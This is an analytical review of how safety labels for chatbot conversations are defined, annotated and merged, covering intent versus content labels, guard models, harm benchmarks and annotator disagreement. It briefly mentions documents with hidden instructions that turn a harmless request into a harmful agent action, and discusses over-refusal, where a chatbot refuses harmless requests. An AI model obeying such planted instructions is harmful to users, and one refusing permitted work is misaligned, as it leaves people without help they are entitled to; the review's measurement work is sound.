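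The bottom-left cell matters more for AI agents, which read documents and use tools. Berlin and Swanda give the example of a document with hidden instructions that turn a harmless request into a harmful action. The hidden instructions are in neither the user's message nor the model's reply, so someone who labelled only the message would find nothing wrong.

The scheme has a weakness for evaluators, though, because it counts content from any source, including the user. If a user pastes in a vicious message about a coworker and asks the chatbot to make it crueller, both labels are "yes" even if the chatbot refuses. Berlin and Swanda recognise this, and treat two "yes" labels as a failure only when the system itself produced or surfaced the material. Their labels don't record who supplied it, so an evaluator would need to add that. The labels don't record refusals either, so a chatbot that refuses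 everything would still look as good as one that refuses only harmful requests.

Berlin and Swanda's experiments compare short definitions with long ones. They don't test two labels against one, so they provide no direct evidence that the split improves anything. Berlin and Swanda argue for the split because nobody can later recover a distinction that was missing from the specification. That seems right, and the 100-message example doesn't need experimental support.

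### How Llama Guard and BeaverTails assign labels

The instructions for Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, specify whether to assess the user's messages or the chatbot's. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, point out that users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it, so judging each is a different task. In their example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the chatbot's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe.

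Unsafe replies to safe requests aren't rare in the training data. Specialists labelled 13,997 request-reply pairs and marked 6,769 requests and 7,447 replies unsafe. Unsafe replies outnumber unsafe requests by 678, so at least that many unsafe replies followed safe requests. Anyone who used the request label in place of the reply label would miss all of them.

Llama Guard uses the same definitions for requests and replies, but they fit replies better. The weapons category, for example, covers statements that encourage or could help people commit weapons crimes, and asking how to build a bomb doesn't help anyone build one. Annotators have to work out for themselves how the definition applies to requests. With a separate definition of intent, they would know what to look for.

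Berlin and Swanda slightly overstate the case when they write that earlier safety classifiers do not separate intent from content, since a harmful request and harmful intent are much the same in a short conversation. The two schemes give different labels when harmful material is supplied by the user or comes from a document.

BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, gives one safety label to a question and its answer together. A pair is labelled safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories, but a good answer can make the pair safe even when the question is harmful. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this "risk neutralization". For example, if someone asks how to shoplift without getting caught and the model replies that stealing is illegal, the pair is safe. Ji and colleagues wanted to avoid filters that reject every alarming question, because a model can often guide the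 user towards a better option.

Under each scheme's rules, four kinds of conversation should get these labels:

| Conversation | Llama Guard: request / reply | BeaverTails: pair | Berlin and Swanda: intent / content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | unsafe / safe | safe | yes / no |
| Harmful request, answered | unsafe / unsafe | unsafe | yes / yes |
| Innocent request, harmful reply | safe / unsafe | unsafe | no / yes |
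| User pastes abuse and asks for worse, refused | unsafe / safe | safe | yes / yes |

BeaverTails has a single label, but it would still distinguish a chatbot that refuses the 20 harmful requests from one that complies, because its rule counts a refused request as safe. The rule "unsafe if anything is harmful" would label both chatbots' exchanges unsafe. The BeaverTails label does not record the user's intent, so a security team could not use "safe" to find would-be shoplifters. The BeaverTails rule also causes problems when researchers combine datasets. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute most of the labels they changed in their BeaverTails sample to this rule and to differences between harm categories.

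### Single turns and long conversations

A conversation may run to dozens of messages, and labels can apply to each turn or to the whole conversation. Two studies of mental health chatbots compared these options. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a model judge scored each chatbot reply together with the user message just before it. The average of these scores closely tracked the score for the full conversation.

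That result helps anyone who can't have a judge reread a long conversation after every turn, but averages can hide important exceptions. The judge saw only one exchange at a time, so its scores could not reflect how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones. For example, if a user asks how long the police usually take to arrive, "About ten minutes" is a harmless reply unless the user mentioned a planned burglary five messages earlier.

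*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares an automatic safety system with human annotators. The system and the annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on the turn at which it first appeared. That disagreement matters little to an evaluator who only counts risky conversations, but it matters more for a filter, which has to intervene at the right moment.

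### Annotators who judge the wrong part

Annotators may judge something other than the unit a specification names. The DICES dataset, which contains many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations, can be used to look for this. In each conversation, a user deliberately tried to provoke the chatbot, and annotators were supposed to judge only its last reply.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer what each annotator was responding to. They listed features that a conversation might have, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: asks a follow-up question", and used a language model to mark which were present in each of the 350 conversations. For each annotator, they then fitted a small set of rules that predicted that person's labels. For example, a rule might classify a conversation as unsafe if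 two particular features occur together. They fitted rules to safety experts' labels in the same way, and looked for rules in an annotator's set that were missing from the experts'.

Under some annotators' rules, a conversation was unsafe if the user behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that these annotators misunderstood the task and judged the whole exchange. They distinguish this from disagreement about values because clearer instructions could fix it.

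The method passed some sensible tests. When the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the fitted rules showed which copy had received which instruction. When five language models labelled two other datasets, the rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels. But on one of those datasets, the rules caught only about 50% to 60% of the items that the models had marked unsafe.

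The evidence about human annotators is weaker. Oesterling and colleagues don't report how many people misread the task, and their rules describe correlations that could have another cause. They found that some annotators thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject when it should have objected. These annotators would also mark many conversations unsafe after a harmful user message, even if they were judging the reply they were meant to judge. A better test would show the same annotators harmful requests followed by flat refusals and see whether they still answered "unsafe".

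The instructions may partly explain why annotators judged the whole conversation instead of the last reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, explain that the screen highlighted the last reply, but they describe the safety questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, bias and so on. The first question, about whether the text was comprehensible, did concern the whole conversation. If annotators saw wording similar to the paper's, their mistake was fairly reasonable.

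Most of the annotators probably didn't make this mistake. If they had, the crowd would probably have marked many conversations unsafe that the experts considered safe, because the users were so often provocative. Aroyo and colleagues report that the majority vote did this in only 4% of conversations, or about 14 of the 350. The opposite disagreement, where the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, occurred in 30%. A minority who misread the task could still distort the labels in an ordinary dataset with three annotators per item. If one annotator in five misread it, about 10% of randomly chosen panels of three would have a majority who did.

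Language models used as judges can also base their labels on the wrong part of a conversation. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, found that some rely on the user's apparent intent or the type of task rather than on what the reply says. The guard model PolyGuard wrongly flagged nearly all the safe replies to several kinds of role-playing request. Another guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, labelled as safe a faithful translation of a sentence that praised smoking and dismissed its dangers, apparently because translation is a harmless task. The benchmark counts that as an error, though one could argue that a translator isn't responsible for the opinions in the original.

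Researchers can at least tell a judge what to look at. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) instructs its judge to consider only the information that the reply supplies, not the harmful intent in the request. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) goes further and uses separate prompts for requests and replies, and the reply prompt has separate questions about refusal and safety.

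### When "harmless" means that the model failed

A label based only on harm can mislead even when annotators judge the right reply. A reply may be harmless because the model recognised a dangerous request and handled it well, or because it didn't understand the question.

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, shows how often this happened with the models of the time. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into saying something harmful. They then chose the more harmful of two possible replies, judging on harm alone, and the other became the preferred, "harmless" reply.

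For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 400 of the conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 preferred conversations into them.

| Why annotators preferred the reply | Share |
|---|---|
| The model handled the harm, by refusing for safety reasons or explaining the problem | 11.8% |
| The model failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
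| The reply was harmful, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

So only about one in eight "harmless" conversations shows the behaviour a developer would want a model to learn. The crowdworkers weren't necessarily wrong, since a string of punctuation marks is less harmful than instructions for a crime. They were comparing two replies, so their label is misleading when someone reads it as a description of one reply.

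The exact percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests, because the researchers sorted the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, and the line between a failure and a clumsy refusal can't always be clear. Newer models also write less nonsense, so the 44.5% figure is a poor guide to today's datasets. But even a large error would leave the "handled the harm" category well short of a majority.

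Chehbouni and colleagues then trained small language models on the data. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the "helpful" part refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones, and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%. Some of those apologies were for not understanding the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the 61% may include some replies that were not refusals.

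## Whether different harms add up to one measurable quantity

A team that labels only the chatbot's reply still has to decide whether an insult and a burglary tip belong in the same score. Safety "is not a unitary concept", as Yu and colleagues write, but many useful scores combine unlike things, so covering several harms doesn't make a label invalid. The team does need a reason why the parts belong together, and measurement theorists recognise two kinds.

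### Reflective and formative measures

In a reflective measure, one underlying trait causes all the items. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, give the example of melancholia. Low mood, tiredness and poor sleep are all effects of it, so they should rise and fall together. In symbols, a person's score on item i is:

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

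Here η is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly it affects item i, and εᵢ is error. Adding the items up makes sense because the errors tend to cancel. The items are also more or less interchangeable, so a questionnaire without the question about tiredness would be less precise but would still measure melancholia.

In a formative measure, the items make up the thing being measured. Avila and colleagues' example is life stress, which researchers can measure by counting events such as a divorce, a job loss or a death in the family. Each event adds to a person's stress, but nobody has to assume that divorced people are more likely to lose their jobs. The equation runs the other way:

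η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

The γs are the events' weights, and ζ covers whatever the list leaves out. Removing divorce from the list would change what the score means.

The Apgar score for newborn babies is a formative index. A doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. The five signs need not correlate for the total to be useful. They aren't equally important, according to *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, but Virginia Apgar left them unweighted because she wanted a score that staff could work out easily while caring for the baby. She also warned that the score could predict survival for groups of babies but not for an individual baby.

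*Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* quotes a test by the methodologists Bollen and Diamantopoulos, which is to imagine a change in one item and consider whether it would change the thing you want to measure. If a melancholic person sleeps better because a neighbour's dog has stopped barking, their melancholia may be much the same, but if they get divorced, their life stress has increased.

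Researchers disagree about whether a formative index measures anything. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) describes critics who think such models confuse a construct with its causes, and defenders who find them coherent if the construct is distinct from the listed causes. Kruasom suggests that a score which is only a weighted list should be called an index or a composite. A merged harm label is probably best seen that way, since it is hard to say what "harmfulness" would be apart from the particular harms. Calling the label an index or a composite claims less than calling it a measurement, but it may be enough for a developer's needs.

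### What each reading asks of a harm label

The reflective reading, in which one underlying trait causes the different harms, is more plausible for chatbots than for conversations. There is little reason to think that a single trait makes a reply both insulting and useful to burglars. But a chatbot with weak safety training might well insult users and help burglars more often than one with thorough training. If so, the chatbots that insult the most users should also give dangerous help most often, and a team could drop one kind of harm from its test without much changing how the chatbots rank.

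The best defence of a merged label is that it is a formative measure, defined by the harms it includes. A developer has to answer for everything its chatbot does, and may want to know how often any harm on a list occurs. Similarly, a restaurant inspector can close a kitchen because of rats or a broken fridge, whether or not the two problems tend to occur together. On this reading, a low correlation between harms is not an objection to the label.

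| | Reflective label | Formative label |
|---|---|---|
| Why the harms belong together | One tendency causes them all | Someone has decided that they all matter for a stated purpose |
| Correlation between harms | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Effect of leaving out a harm | Less precision | A different meaning |
| Weights | Make little difference | Make a large difference and need reasons |
| Main evidence | Harms correlate even when measured in different ways | The list is complete, and the labels for each harm are accurate |

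The formative defence therefore requires a list of harms and a rule for combining them. The one-sentence specification in the burglary example has neither. BeaverTails, with its 14 named categories, comes much closer to meeting these requirements.

A team can also switch between the two readings without noticing. Kruasom describes a researcher who starts with a broad list, removes the items that correlate weakly with the rest, and reports a reliable scale under the original name. If a safety team did this and leaks of private information correlated weakly with the other harms, its "harmfulness" score would become more consistent because it no longer covered privacy.

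### The rule that one yes is enough

A simple way to build a formative label is to ask about each harm separately and mark the item unsafe if any answer is yes. BeaverTails and the DICES dataset do this.

The any-yes rule has an advantage over averaging. Avila and colleagues warn that when a score averages unrelated items, one high value can be hidden by many low ones. A reply with a working bomb recipe and no other fault would get one yes out of 16, an average of 0.06, but the any-yes rule would label it unsafe.

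The disadvantage is that every extra question is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that an annotator looks at a harmless conversation and wrongly answers yes to each question with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through k questions without one is (1 − f)ᵏ, so:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 16 questions and a false-yes rate of 2%, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%.

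| False-yes rate per question | 1 question | 5 questions | 16 questions | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 8% | 14% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 28% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 56% | 79% |

Suppose an annotator answers 16 yes-or-no questions about each conversation and flags it as unsafe if any answer is yes. The annotator is right 98% of the time on each question, and errors on different questions are independent. If 50 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe and the annotator catches them all, the annotator will also flag about 262 of the 950 harmless ones. The reported unsafe rate will be 31% instead of 5%, and only about one in six flagged conversations will be unsafe. Keeping false alarms down to 2% of harmless conversations would require a false-yes rate of about 0.13% on each question, or one in 800.

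Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An annotator who misunderstands a conversation may wrongly tick several boxes at once, so the same number of false yeses affects fewer conversations. The false-alarm rate would be 2% if all the false yeses fell on the same conversations, and 32% if no two fell on the same one. A team can find out where its own rate falls in this range by having experts check a sample of conversations that have exactly one yes.

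With several annotators, the error rate depends heavily on the order in which their answers are combined. Suppose three people answer the 16 questions, with independent errors at the same 2% rate. If the any-yes rule first reduces each person's answers to safe or unsafe and a majority vote then decides, about 19% of harmless conversations are labeled unsafe. If a majority vote decides each question first and the any-yes rule is applied last, about 1.9% are. The first order can label a conversation unsafe when two people report different harms, whereas the second requires at least two people to report the same harm.

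The any-yes rule also ignores how severe the harms are and how many a reply contains. A reply that calls the user an idiot gets the same label as one that explains how to poison a reservoir, and a reply with five serious harms counts no more than a reply with one mild one. Two chatbots with equal totals can therefore differ greatly in the harm they do.

The choice of questions also weights the harms, though less obviously. Avila and colleagues point out that an index with more items on one aspect gives that aspect more weight, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose 10 of the 16 questions are about kinds of offensive language and one is about weapons. If each question has a 2% false-yes rate, a harmless conversation has an 18% chance of a false alarm about offensive language and a 2% chance of one about weapons. Splitting "hate speech" into separate questions for race, religion and gender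 would raise the unsafe rate a little even if the chatbot stayed the same.

Equal weights can be a reasonable choice. An early version of the Human Development Index, which compares countries, gave equal weight by design to long life, education and standard of living. Equal weights also make sense for a filter, because it blocks the message whatever the harm. They are harder to defend in a score meant to show people how dangerous a chatbot is.

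Health researchers can set unequal weights by, for example, asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferring from their choices how much each outcome matters to them. A safety team could similarly ask people whether it would be worse for a chatbot to insult a hundred users or to help one user break into a neighbour's flat. But Avila and colleagues note that health researchers haven't settled whether patients or the general public should make these choices. Safety teams would face the same problem, since the insulted users and the neighbour might well disagree about which harm is worse.

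### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 about safety and 17 about abilities such as reasoning. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured. This gave seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias) and four ability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation).

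The main analysis excludes eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best models scored hardly better than the middling ones. On the other four, the rankings seemed to depend on whether a model gave its answer in the expected format.

For the remaining 48, they compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed rankings.

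Benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of benchmarks for the same ability, which mostly agreed. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that scored well on one benchmark could easily score poorly on another with the same stated aim.

Their second method used individual answers from the 37 benchmarks that score each one as right or wrong. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests. The chance that a model gets an item right depends on the model's level of the trait, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

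P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this equation twice, once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same trait, a second θ should hardly help. The second θ improved AUC by 0.012 on average for benchmarks of the same ability and by 0.032 for benchmarks of the same safety concept. Both gains are small, but the gain for safety benchmarks is nearly three times as large.

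Refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were the most clearly separate concepts. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using separate θs improved AUC by 0.062 across the two concepts, the largest gain for any pair of concepts. The gain was 0.021 within refusal and 0.010 within over-refusal.

A single tendency to be cautious could explain this, because it would improve one score and worsen the other. An equation with one shared θ can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Whether there is one trait or two unrelated ones, adding the scores and calling the total "safety" would be a mistake. A chatbot that refused everything would get full marks for refusal and none for avoiding over-refusal, and its total could match that of a chatbot that was mediocre at both.

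Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark works can matter more than which bias it tests. When they compared tests of gender and racial bias, gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same bias from different benchmarks. The average difference between these correlations was 0.72, which is very large on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as well as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free answers scored by a model judge. With only two categories, model judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

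The format result is less convincing than the bias result. Of the three concepts, only refusal has benchmarks scored by model judges, and all but one of its benchmarks are scored this way. The benchmarks scored by a judge are therefore almost the same set as the benchmarks about refusal, and the result may partly reflect that reasoning and comprehension are hard to tell apart. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, does group with other multiple-choice tests, as it should if format explains the grouping, but it is only one benchmark.

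Desai and colleagues don't take weak correlations as evidence that a safety benchmark is badly made, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions. They give the Apgar score as an example of an index whose parts need not correlate. Benchmark creators often describe their aims so vaguely that two benchmarks in the same group may legitimately measure different things. The item-level method assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, which may be false. General ability could also explain some of the correlations, and the analysis doesn't control for it.

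The weak agreement persists among newer models. Splitting the models by release date, at October 2024, gives a gap between ability and safety benchmarks of 0.21 for the older half and 0.38 for the newer half.

The study compares whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether insults and dangerous help tend to occur together within a single dataset. Two refusal benchmarks can disagree because they have different prompts, different judges or different mixtures of harms. For a formative index, a different mixture of harms is enough to explain the disagreement. Two indexes with different parts can both be sound and still rank models differently, just as two countries' cost-of-living figures can differ because one includes rent. In that case, the two scores are not interchangeable, even though both are called "refusal".

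### Agreement on particular harms

Khan and Hadfield-Menell made a similar comparison for each harm separately, using the five benchmarks and 13 models described earlier. They calculated how closely different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models for a given harm, and how closely the rankings for that harm matched those for other harms on the same benchmark. If the rankings depend more on the harm than on the benchmark, the first correlation should be higher.

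| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
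| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four harms pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, differences that small could easily be chance. The harms in the bottom three rows fall well short. For example, a model's privacy rank in one benchmark is a rather poor guide to its privacy rank in another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory, partly because they matched harms by name, and two benchmarks may include quite different prompts under "privacy".

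The right-hand column is the best evidence so far for the reflective reading. On a given benchmark, models that comply with one kind of harmful request tend to comply with the others, as we would expect if a general tendency to comply lay behind all of them. The choice of models probably strengthens this pattern, because three of the 13 were altered to stop them refusing and will comply with almost anything.

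Another explanation is that all the harms on a benchmark share a scorer, so a lenient or eccentric scorer would affect them all in the same way. This can't be the full explanation for the first six harms, because their rankings also agree across benchmarks with different scorers. Comparing fraud on one benchmark with malware on another would help to separate the explanations, since both the harm and the scorer would differ.

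So a merged score for fraud, malware, physical harm and similar harms may well reflect one tendency, at least across models like these. The evidence for adding hate, political campaigning and privacy is much weaker. A team that includes them would have to defend the total as a formative index.

### Harms that occur together in one message

The correlations above are between models. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about individual messages in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*. They relabelled three existing datasets, two of users' prompts and one of models' replies, using 15 categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. Fourteen are harms, such as fraud, malware and adult content, and the last is "none of the above". For the validation and test items, ten annotators independently ticked every category that applied, and a category counted if most of them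 ticked it.

The result was 24,034 labels on 15,063 items, or about 1.6 per item. (The paper's table of dataset sizes adds up to only 10,000 such items, which would make the average 2.4.) A harmless item can get only one label, "none of the above", so if those labels are in the total, the average for harmful items is higher. A request for a fake vaccination record, for example, involves illegal activity, fraud and health.

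Many datasets record only the most prominent category, and Kou and colleagues show how this can make a good detector look bad. In one of their examples, a user describes an illegal trade in sexual images of children. The original label is "illegal activity". A detector that answers "illegal activity" and "child exploitation" is right on both counts, but the second answer is scored as a mistake. Here is how that detector compares with one that answers only "illegal activity":

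| | F1 with one recorded category | F1 with both categories recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Names both harms | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Names only "illegal activity" | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If the answer key lists only one harm category per item, a detector that correctly finds two can score lower than one that finds only the listed category. In a dataset that averages 1.6 correct categories per item, a perfect detector would have a precision of about 63% against such a key. At 2.4 categories, its precision would be about 42%. These labels also make training worse, because the detector gets no credit for finding the second harm.

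A merged binary label avoids this particular problem, because "unsafe" is correct whether a message contains one harm or several. This is a reason not to replace it with a rule that annotators must pick one category.

Labels that occur together are weak evidence that the harms share a cause, because the categories can overlap. Fraud and malware are usually illegal, so a message about either will often get the "illegal activity" label too.

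The choice of messages can also mislead in the other direction, by making unrelated harms look negatively correlated. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 messages contain an insult and 5% contain a dangerous request, independently of each other. Then 25 messages contain both, 475 contain only an insult, and 475 contain only a dangerous request. A researcher who looks only at these 975 harmful messages will find a dangerous request in 5% of those with an insult and in all of those without one. Measuring whether harms occur together therefore requires a sample that includes harmless messages.

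Some of Kou and colleagues' labels also include harms that don't apply. A majority of annotators labelled a question about why Haiti struggles to govern itself as political campaigning and as a high-risk government decision, a category intended for things like the misuse of law enforcement. A majority also labelled a question about whether all Jewish people hate Christians as illegal activity as well as hateful content. With 14 harms to consider, annotators have many chances to select one that doesn't apply. A majority vote won't remove these errors if most annotators read the categories too loosely.

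The annotators quite likely shared an interpretation here, because all 16 were men from the same country with some training in machine learning. Kou and colleagues think their similar backgrounds matter little because the task is "objective and category-driven", but the label on the Haiti question suggests that the categories left much to the annotators' judgment.

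## What is lost when annotators' votes are merged

Most harm datasets keep only one label per item, usually the majority vote, even when several people have judged it. Voting removes much of the random error, but it also discards the evidence of how contested an item was and who dissented.

### From 32 patterns of votes to two labels

Five annotators who each answer "safe" or "unsafe" can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of votes. A soft label, which records only the share who answered "unsafe", reduces these to six values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on). A majority vote leaves only two values, so the burglary conversation, which annotators voted unsafe by 3 to 2, gets the same label as one that all five marked unsafe.

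In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) measure the disagreement about an item as the variance of its votes:

disagreement = (unsafe votes × safe votes) / (all votes)²

If a share p of annotators vote "unsafe", the variance of their votes is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 for a 3–2 vote, almost the maximum of 0.25, and 0 for a 5–0 vote. When the majority in both cases votes "unsafe", a guard model trained on majority labels is trained on both conversations as equally clear examples of unsafe content.

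A small panel can also easily produce a majority by chance. If five annotators flipped coins, they would split 3–2 in one direction or the other 62.5% of the time and be unanimous about 6% of the time. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) recommend at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no question, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. With 12 annotators, the vote would have to be at least 10–2 to be significant under the usual two-sided 5% test.

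Adding more annotators doesn't help a minority. Suppose one annotator in five belongs to a group that a certain kind of joke demeans. Everyone in the group marks these jokes unsafe, and everyone else marks them safe. If five randomly chosen annotators vote on each joke, the group will have a majority only about 6% of the time, and the other jokes will be labelled safe. With panels of 25, fewer than one joke in a thousand will be labelled unsafe. If the same five people vote on every joke and only one of them belongs to the group, all the jokes will be labelled safe.

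The same 6% appeared earlier as an argument for voting, but voting suppresses a minority's views just as effectively as it suppresses occasional mistakes. Whether this is desirable depends on how much of the dissent is error and how much is real disagreement.

Soft labels only partly solve this problem. Suppose five people label ten jokes, and each joke gets four votes for safe and one for harmful. The soft label is 0.2 every time, whether one person cast all ten harmful votes or each of the five cast two. The first pattern looks like a consistent view and the second looks more like noise, but a researcher can tell them apart only if the dataset links each vote to an anonymous annotator ID.

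### The perspectivist proposal

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), an early statement of perspectivist ideas, drew on experiments in which crowdworkers read sentences from medical text and chose the relation each expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. People disagreed about this one, and their answers included "treats" and "prevents". The disagreement was reasonable because the sentence only hints at what antibiotics do.

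Aroyo and Welty therefore treat disagreement as information about the sentence. They count the votes for each possible relation and keep all the totals. One sentence in their data received 13 votes, all for the same relation. Another received 12 votes spread over five answers, and the most common answer, "other", had only four. A dataset with one label per sentence would not show this difference in agreement.

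Aroyo and Welty list seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that each item has one correct interpretation, that detailed guidelines improve labels and that experts are better annotators. They argue that strict guidelines raise agreement by forcing people into choices they may not believe. Experts can also be worse for some purposes. Their medical experts marked a sentence as stating that haemophilia causes a joint disease because they knew this to be true, although the sentence mentioned only a "relationship". Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but one can keep the vote counts without believing that.

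Under some measures of annotator quality, a worker who consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker counts as low quality. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it could also exclude the only member of a minority group on a panel, whose answers might match nobody else's.

Basile and colleagues named the approach and distinguished two versions, which Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) also describe in a shorter paper with the same title. Weak perspectivism means collecting many judgments of each item but usually reducing them to one label, perhaps by discussion or by a vote that gives reliable annotators more weight. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels when training or testing a model. Publishing the individual labels is a separate step that lets other researchers use the strong version, and the Perspectivist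 Data Manifesto asks dataset creators to do it.

The boundary between weak and strong perspectivism is a little blurry. Basile and colleagues describe repeating an item in the training data once per vote as the easiest form of strong perspectivism, but they classify it as weak in their table of methods. For harm labels, it is more useful to ask at what stage, if any, the individual votes are lost.

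Cabitza and colleagues use an example from radiology to show that a majority label may represent almost nobody. Thirteen experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time, so even the closest match differed from it on about 47 images. Some of these differences were presumably mistaken diagnoses rather than differences in perspective.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports on 82 people who labelled emotions in online comments. For "disgust", the majority label had a kappa below 0.3 with 27 of the 82. These 27 don't necessarily hold a distinct view of what is disgusting, because disgust is rare in these comments and kappa tends to be low for rare labels. Some of the annotators also labelled very few comments.

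### What 104 people made of 350 conversations

Aroyo later led the team that built DICES, a dataset for studying disagreement about chatbot safety. According to Aroyo and colleagues, most annotation tasks use three to five people per conversation. For one part of DICES, they recruited 123 people in the United States, who each rated all 350 adversarial conversations. The team removed 19 of them for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters included 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

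Annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of company policy. An annotator's overall rating was unsafe if they answered "yes" to any question, unsure if they answered "unsure" to at least one and "yes" to none, and safe otherwise. Of the 36,400 overall ratings, about 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

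A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five more experts checked the label. In *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compare these labels with the crowd's majority vote. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 161 (46%) | 105 (30%) |
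| Crowd majority: unsafe | 14 (4%) | 70 (20%) |

The crowd and expert labels disagree on 34% of conversations, and the experts chose unsafe in nearly nine out of ten of these. Cohen's kappa is only (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32. The crowd labeled fewer conversations unsafe than the experts did, even though counting any "yes" as unsafe before taking the vote tends to produce more unsafe labels.

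Majority voting also lowered the overall unsafe rate. Individual annotators chose "unsafe" 33% of the time, but the majority did so for only 24% of conversations. Many conversations had a sizeable minority of unsafe votes, which were not counted in the merged total.

In one conversation, the user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts marked the conversation unsafe for bias, while 70 of the 104 annotators marked it safe. If the other 34 all considered it unsafe, a random panel of three would have labelled it unsafe about a quarter of the time. Davani and colleagues point out that majority labels are inconsistent across a dataset because different people usually label different items. Two nearly identical conversations can therefore get opposite labels.

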